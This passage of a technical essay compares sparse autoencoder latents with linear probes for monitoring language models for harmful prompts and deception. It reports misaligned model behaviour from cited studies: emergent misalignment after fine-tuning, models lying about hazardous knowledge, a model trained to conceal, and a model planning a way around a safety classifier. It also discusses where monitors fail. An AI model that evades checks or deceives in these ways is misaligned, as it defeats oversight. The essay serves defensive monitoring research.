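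In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this on harmful and harmless user prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful ones included jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

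The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it had trained on and 0.999 on new kinds. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. A classifier with about 20 latents fitted that set well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a classifier with few inputs has less room to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

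They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new kinds. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Even a loss of 0.048 matters a great deal when bad responses are rare. The table shows what an AUROC implies at the example's false alarm rate of 1,000 per million. It assumes that the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions with equal spread.

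| AUROC | Bad responses caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 10 |

Under these assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would match all five latents in the example. Real scores can have heavier tails, so a developer should measure the detection rate directly at the chosen limit.

The broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 classification tasks, from spotting spam to recognising basketball players' names. It tests whether adding classifiers built on latents to five standard methods improves results. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose latent-based classifiers for 14 tasks, and including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including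 them gave no consistent gain when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

Their results also show how a weak baseline can make latents look useful. When both used activations from only the last token, latents beat the baseline on 2.2 percent of tasks. Taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this share to 19.6 percent, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

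Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC was only 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. A developer monitoring a multilingual model for deception could choose a similarly narrow latent without noticing if they collected only English examples.

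For detecting deception, the kind of lie matters more than whether a probe reads latents or activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from a data set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. One probe read Gemma 2 27B's activations, and another read the 131,072 latents of an SAE for the same layer. They tested both probes on four kinds of lie from a different source.

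| Kind of lie | AUROC from activations | AUROC from latents | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The first two columns never differ by more than 0.05, while each falls by more than 0.3 from the top row to the bottom. The last column comes from a probe that was trained on half of each test set and used the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the answer was deceptive. Information about deception was therefore partly available, but probes trained on other lies did not detect it. Values below 0.5 mean that a probe ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers. In another model, Mistral Small,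 the probe on activations scored about 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge.

In Mistral Small, training on all three kinds of lie together did not give the best result on any test set. Moustafa and colleagues suggest using separate probes for different contexts, with another component to choose among them. This is the supervised equivalent of monitoring several child features instead of their parent feature. The researchers did not test performance under the strict limits on false alarms that a working monitor would need.

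Detection results like these, whether good or bad, do not show whether the latents are right. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly with few latents. Good detection, in turn, may not depend on the particular latents an SAE learns. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 directions for Gemma 3 4B without training an SAE, using the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token predictions. On four text classification data sets, this dictionary achieved 92 to 100 percent of a trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

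### Detection at different dictionary sizes

Kantamneni and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on size. They tried all the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B on their classification tasks and found that size hardly mattered, though smaller dictionaries did slightly better on average. Dictionaries with a higher L0 did better, as did classifiers that could use more latents. The main experiments used sizes of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.

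Dictionary size could still make a large difference to a monitor, even though the average is flat. The average includes classifiers that could combine many latents and so recover a split concept from its children. In the example, a classifier with five inputs would do slightly better with the larger dictionary, while one with a single input would do much worse. The average also covers ordinary topics and uses AUROC, so it is weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch rare deception with few false alarms.

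*Shaped SAEs* (2026) also supports giving sparsity at least as much attention as size. For its SAE design, 320 active latents gave the best results on one set of probing tasks, whether the dictionary had 16,000 or 32,000 latents. On a second benchmark, though, 320 was among the best settings but not always the best.

Researchers usually choose a size for other reasons. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. It chose 16 because smaller dictionaries gave broad, unclear latents and larger ones had many latents that were never active. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, increased the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, but the number in use rose only from 1,497 to 9,228. It therefore used the smallest size.

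These are sensible ways to avoid waste, but a dictionary can reconstruct activations efficiently and still miss the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

### Finding behaviours before defining them

A linear probe needs someone to name the behaviour and label examples of it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement explains the mixed record of SAEs, which do badly at acting on known concepts and well at discovering unknown ones. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original activation, so a probe with good labels has the advantage. But an SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts that a researcher can search without knowing in advance which will matter. One of the paper's examples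 is finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it.

Smith and colleagues found latents useful in this way while preparing their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks too.

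Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar success with a latent for ungrammatical sentences. It often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar data set, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent did better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. However, the researchers could also find the suspicious sentences with an ordinary probe, so the SAE was convenient but not necessary for discovering the problem.

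The discovery argument favours larger dictionaries, since rare concepts get their own latents only when a dictionary is big enough. But it isn't a reason to keep using those latents as detectors. Once a developer has used them to find a kind of deception that nobody had listed, the developer can collect examples of it and train a probe.

DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) later described the team's new approach, which judges methods by their results on concrete safety-related tasks.

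### How laboratories use latents

OpenAI has published the most detailed example. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small data set of bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance. After this further training, the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most. They then steered the model with each one and graded the answers. Of the ten latents that most influenced misaligned behaviour, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the toxic persona latent.

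The change in this one latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The latent also gave an early warning, because its activation rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

This test evaluates whole models, with activations averaged over many tokens and prompts. A monitor that judges one response at a time cannot average out noise this way, so it could perform much worse. Wang and colleagues add that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, a language model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief.

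Their results also illustrate the risk of monitoring only one latent. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned and often incoherent answers, yet the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. The researchers think these models had a different problem, which a monitor based on that latent alone would probably have missed.

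Three of the ten latents respond to different kinds of sarcasm, found in bad advice, reported speech and fiction. Their directions are similar but not identical, as one would expect if a single feature had split into three. A smaller dictionary might have had one latent for all three kinds, but the study used only one dictionary size.

OpenAI has since changed how it selects latents. A latent can become more active after fine-tuning without causing the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate each latent's effect on a particular answer. Let $a$ be the activation vector, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the latent's decoder direction, and $g$ the gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer's loss changes as the activation changes. The estimate is

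$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

The estimated effect of removing a latent is large when its direction is unusually strong in the activation and also makes the answer more likely. Removing each of the roughly 2 million latents separately would be impractical because each would require its own run of the model. The formula uses a single gradient to estimate all the effects, but it is an approximation and can fail when the effect is far from linear.

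Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed the difference in $\delta_i$ between good and bad answers to the same prompt. In both of their case studies, the 100 latents with the largest difference included more latents that could change the behaviour than the 100 chosen by activation did. The method also needs only one model, so a developer can use it without an earlier, well-behaved version to compare against.

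The same latent ranked first in both the study of general misalignment and the study of excessive agreement with users' beliefs. It was most active on long political arguments, and strengthening it made the model provocative and aggressive. One latent may therefore cover both behaviours, which is useful for a broad monitor. It could also raise false alarms on harmless political writing, so a developer would need to test the monitor on such texts.

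OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several latents related to a helpful assistant became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and that these latents also affected behaviour. A monitor could therefore watch for latents that become less active as well as those that become more active.

Anthropic uses latents mainly to investigate behaviour that it has already found. In February 2026, it listed them among its practical tools for assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives detailed cases. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Latents related to evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote the plan, although the text did not mention concealment.

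A second tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the evasion of a check but were not evidence that the model considered it wrong. A monitor for deliberate deception would need to distinguish evasion the model considers wrong from evasion it considers legitimate.

Refusals may be another source of false alarms. In Anthropic's steering experiments, strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code often made the model stop and refuse rather than behave more riskily. If the latent is also strongly active when the model refuses without steering, a high reading could come from a response that needs no review.

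Anthropic has also used latents more systematically during training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts from training and used latents for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. However, Anthropic used probes and the tool that describes activations in words to detect whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

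No laboratory appears to have published a comparison of dictionary sizes for safety monitoring. Wang and colleagues list 2.1 million latents among their training settings without explaining the choice, and OpenAI used a dictionary of about the same size in later posts. Large dictionaries make sense for investigations that start without specific features to look for, but these studies do not show that a smaller one would have detected less.

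### A procedure for choosing

The procedure below combines the psychologists' checks with the evidence on detection. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What factor analysis contributes | Tested on latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the behaviour and its subtypes | The choice of items limits which factors can appear | In part; Moustafa and colleagues show that the kind of lie affects detection |
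| Collect labelled cases | Separate samples for choosing and checking units | Yes, in studies of probes |
| Obtain several sizes and seeds | Extract every level and check which units replicate | Yes for stability, but apparently not for detection of deception |
| Trace the relevant latents | Compare all pairs of levels | In part, but not for safety monitoring |
| Measure recall and false alarms | Broad and narrow scales suit different outcomes | Only as averages over general tasks |
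| Repeat on new data and after updates | A factor may not carry over to a new population | New data, yes; updates, no |
| Compare with a linear probe | Compare factor scales with scales built for the outcome | Yes, repeatedly |
| Choose one size, several or a nested dictionary | Units from different levels can be useful together | No, a proposal |

The definition should specify what counts as deception. A false statement is an error if the model treats it as true, but may be a lie if it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. The subtypes should cover the form of the lie, the setting and the language. The developer also needs near misses such as fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes. Searching a large dictionary for latents that activate differently on honest and deceptive responses may suggest subtypes missing from the first list.

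The number of cases needed depends on how precise the results must be. To measure a detection rate of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 140 cases of each subtype. With only the 25 cases in the example, a measured rate of 28 percent could reflect a true rate from about 14 to 48 percent. Measuring the false alarm rate requires far more data. At a rate of 1,000 per million, 10,000 honest responses would produce only about ten false alarms, and the count could easily be five or fifteen by chance. With 100,000 responses, the expected count is about 100, with a margin of roughly 20.

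Training dictionaries at three sizes, with three seeds each, would be a reasonable start. All nine should share the same training text and L0, with enough training for the largest. If two dictionaries of the same size but different seeds differ as much as two of different sizes, the developer has no good evidence for preferring either size. Using public collections reduces the training needed, but they may offer only one seed.

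The developer starts tracing with the latents that best separate deceptive from honest responses in each dictionary, looks for their counterparts at every other size by comparing both directions and activations, and then examines the cases that the watched latents miss. In the example, the parent misses 70 deceptive responses. The developer can list the other latents active on those responses and discard any that are just as active on honest ones. This should reveal the four children even if their directions are unlike the parent's. The attribution formula could then help identify which of them influence the answer.

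In a large dictionary, some latents are likely to seem to detect deception by chance. If each of 2.1 million latents were active on one response in a thousand, regardless of whether the response was deceptive, about five would still be active on three or more of the 25 fabrications. The developer should therefore choose latents on one part of the data, set thresholds on another and measure the result on a third.

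For a fair comparison, every candidate monitor should have the same false alarm limit. The developer then records recall for each subtype, paying special attention to the lowest. The choice of which tokens to include also matters. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model that Anthropic had trained to deceive, and found 43 latents whose activity differed between concealing and confessing. The pattern appeared again in another release of the data when the analysis used only the assistant's responses, but not when it averaged over whole conversations.

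The held-out data should include unfamiliar kinds of cases, such as the new jailbreaks Smith and colleagues used. Testing on a subtype that the developer left out when choosing the latents gives some idea of how the monitor would handle an unforeseen form of deception. The developer should repeat the measurements after each model update. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed late in training, so a latent that was once a good warning sign may stop being one. If the developer trains a new SAE for the updated model, they will also need to match the latents again.

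The linear probe should get the same labelled cases, tokens and limit as the latents. Comparing a set of narrow latents with one probe per subtype is fairer than comparing it with a single probe for everything. If the probes also perform better on unfamiliar cases, they should be used for monitoring, and latents can help reviewers understand what the probes flag.

If latents remain competitive, the simplest choice is a single dictionary that does at least as well as the others on every subtype and across seeds. Using two sizes together makes sense when they miss different cases. If their misses were independent, adding the broad latent to the five narrow ones would raise the number caught from 90 to 98, but it could double the false alarms to 2,000. That would mean up to 125 additional false alarms for each of the eight extra detections, compared with about 11 for each of the first 90.

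A nested dictionary could provide both broad and narrow latents and reduce absorption. On general probing tasks in *Shaped SAEs*, a Matryoshka SAE with 32,000 latents matched the paper's own design at one layer and beat it at another, with 40 active latents in each. Those tasks weren't specific to deception, so a developer would still have to check every subtype of it.

In the invented example, the larger dictionary is worth using only if the developer finds all four children and they reappear with other seeds. With only three, the monitor would catch 75 cases and raise 800 false alarms, while the broad latent alone catches 80 cases. A developer who can review 1,000 false alarms but has found only three children should keep the smaller dictionary.
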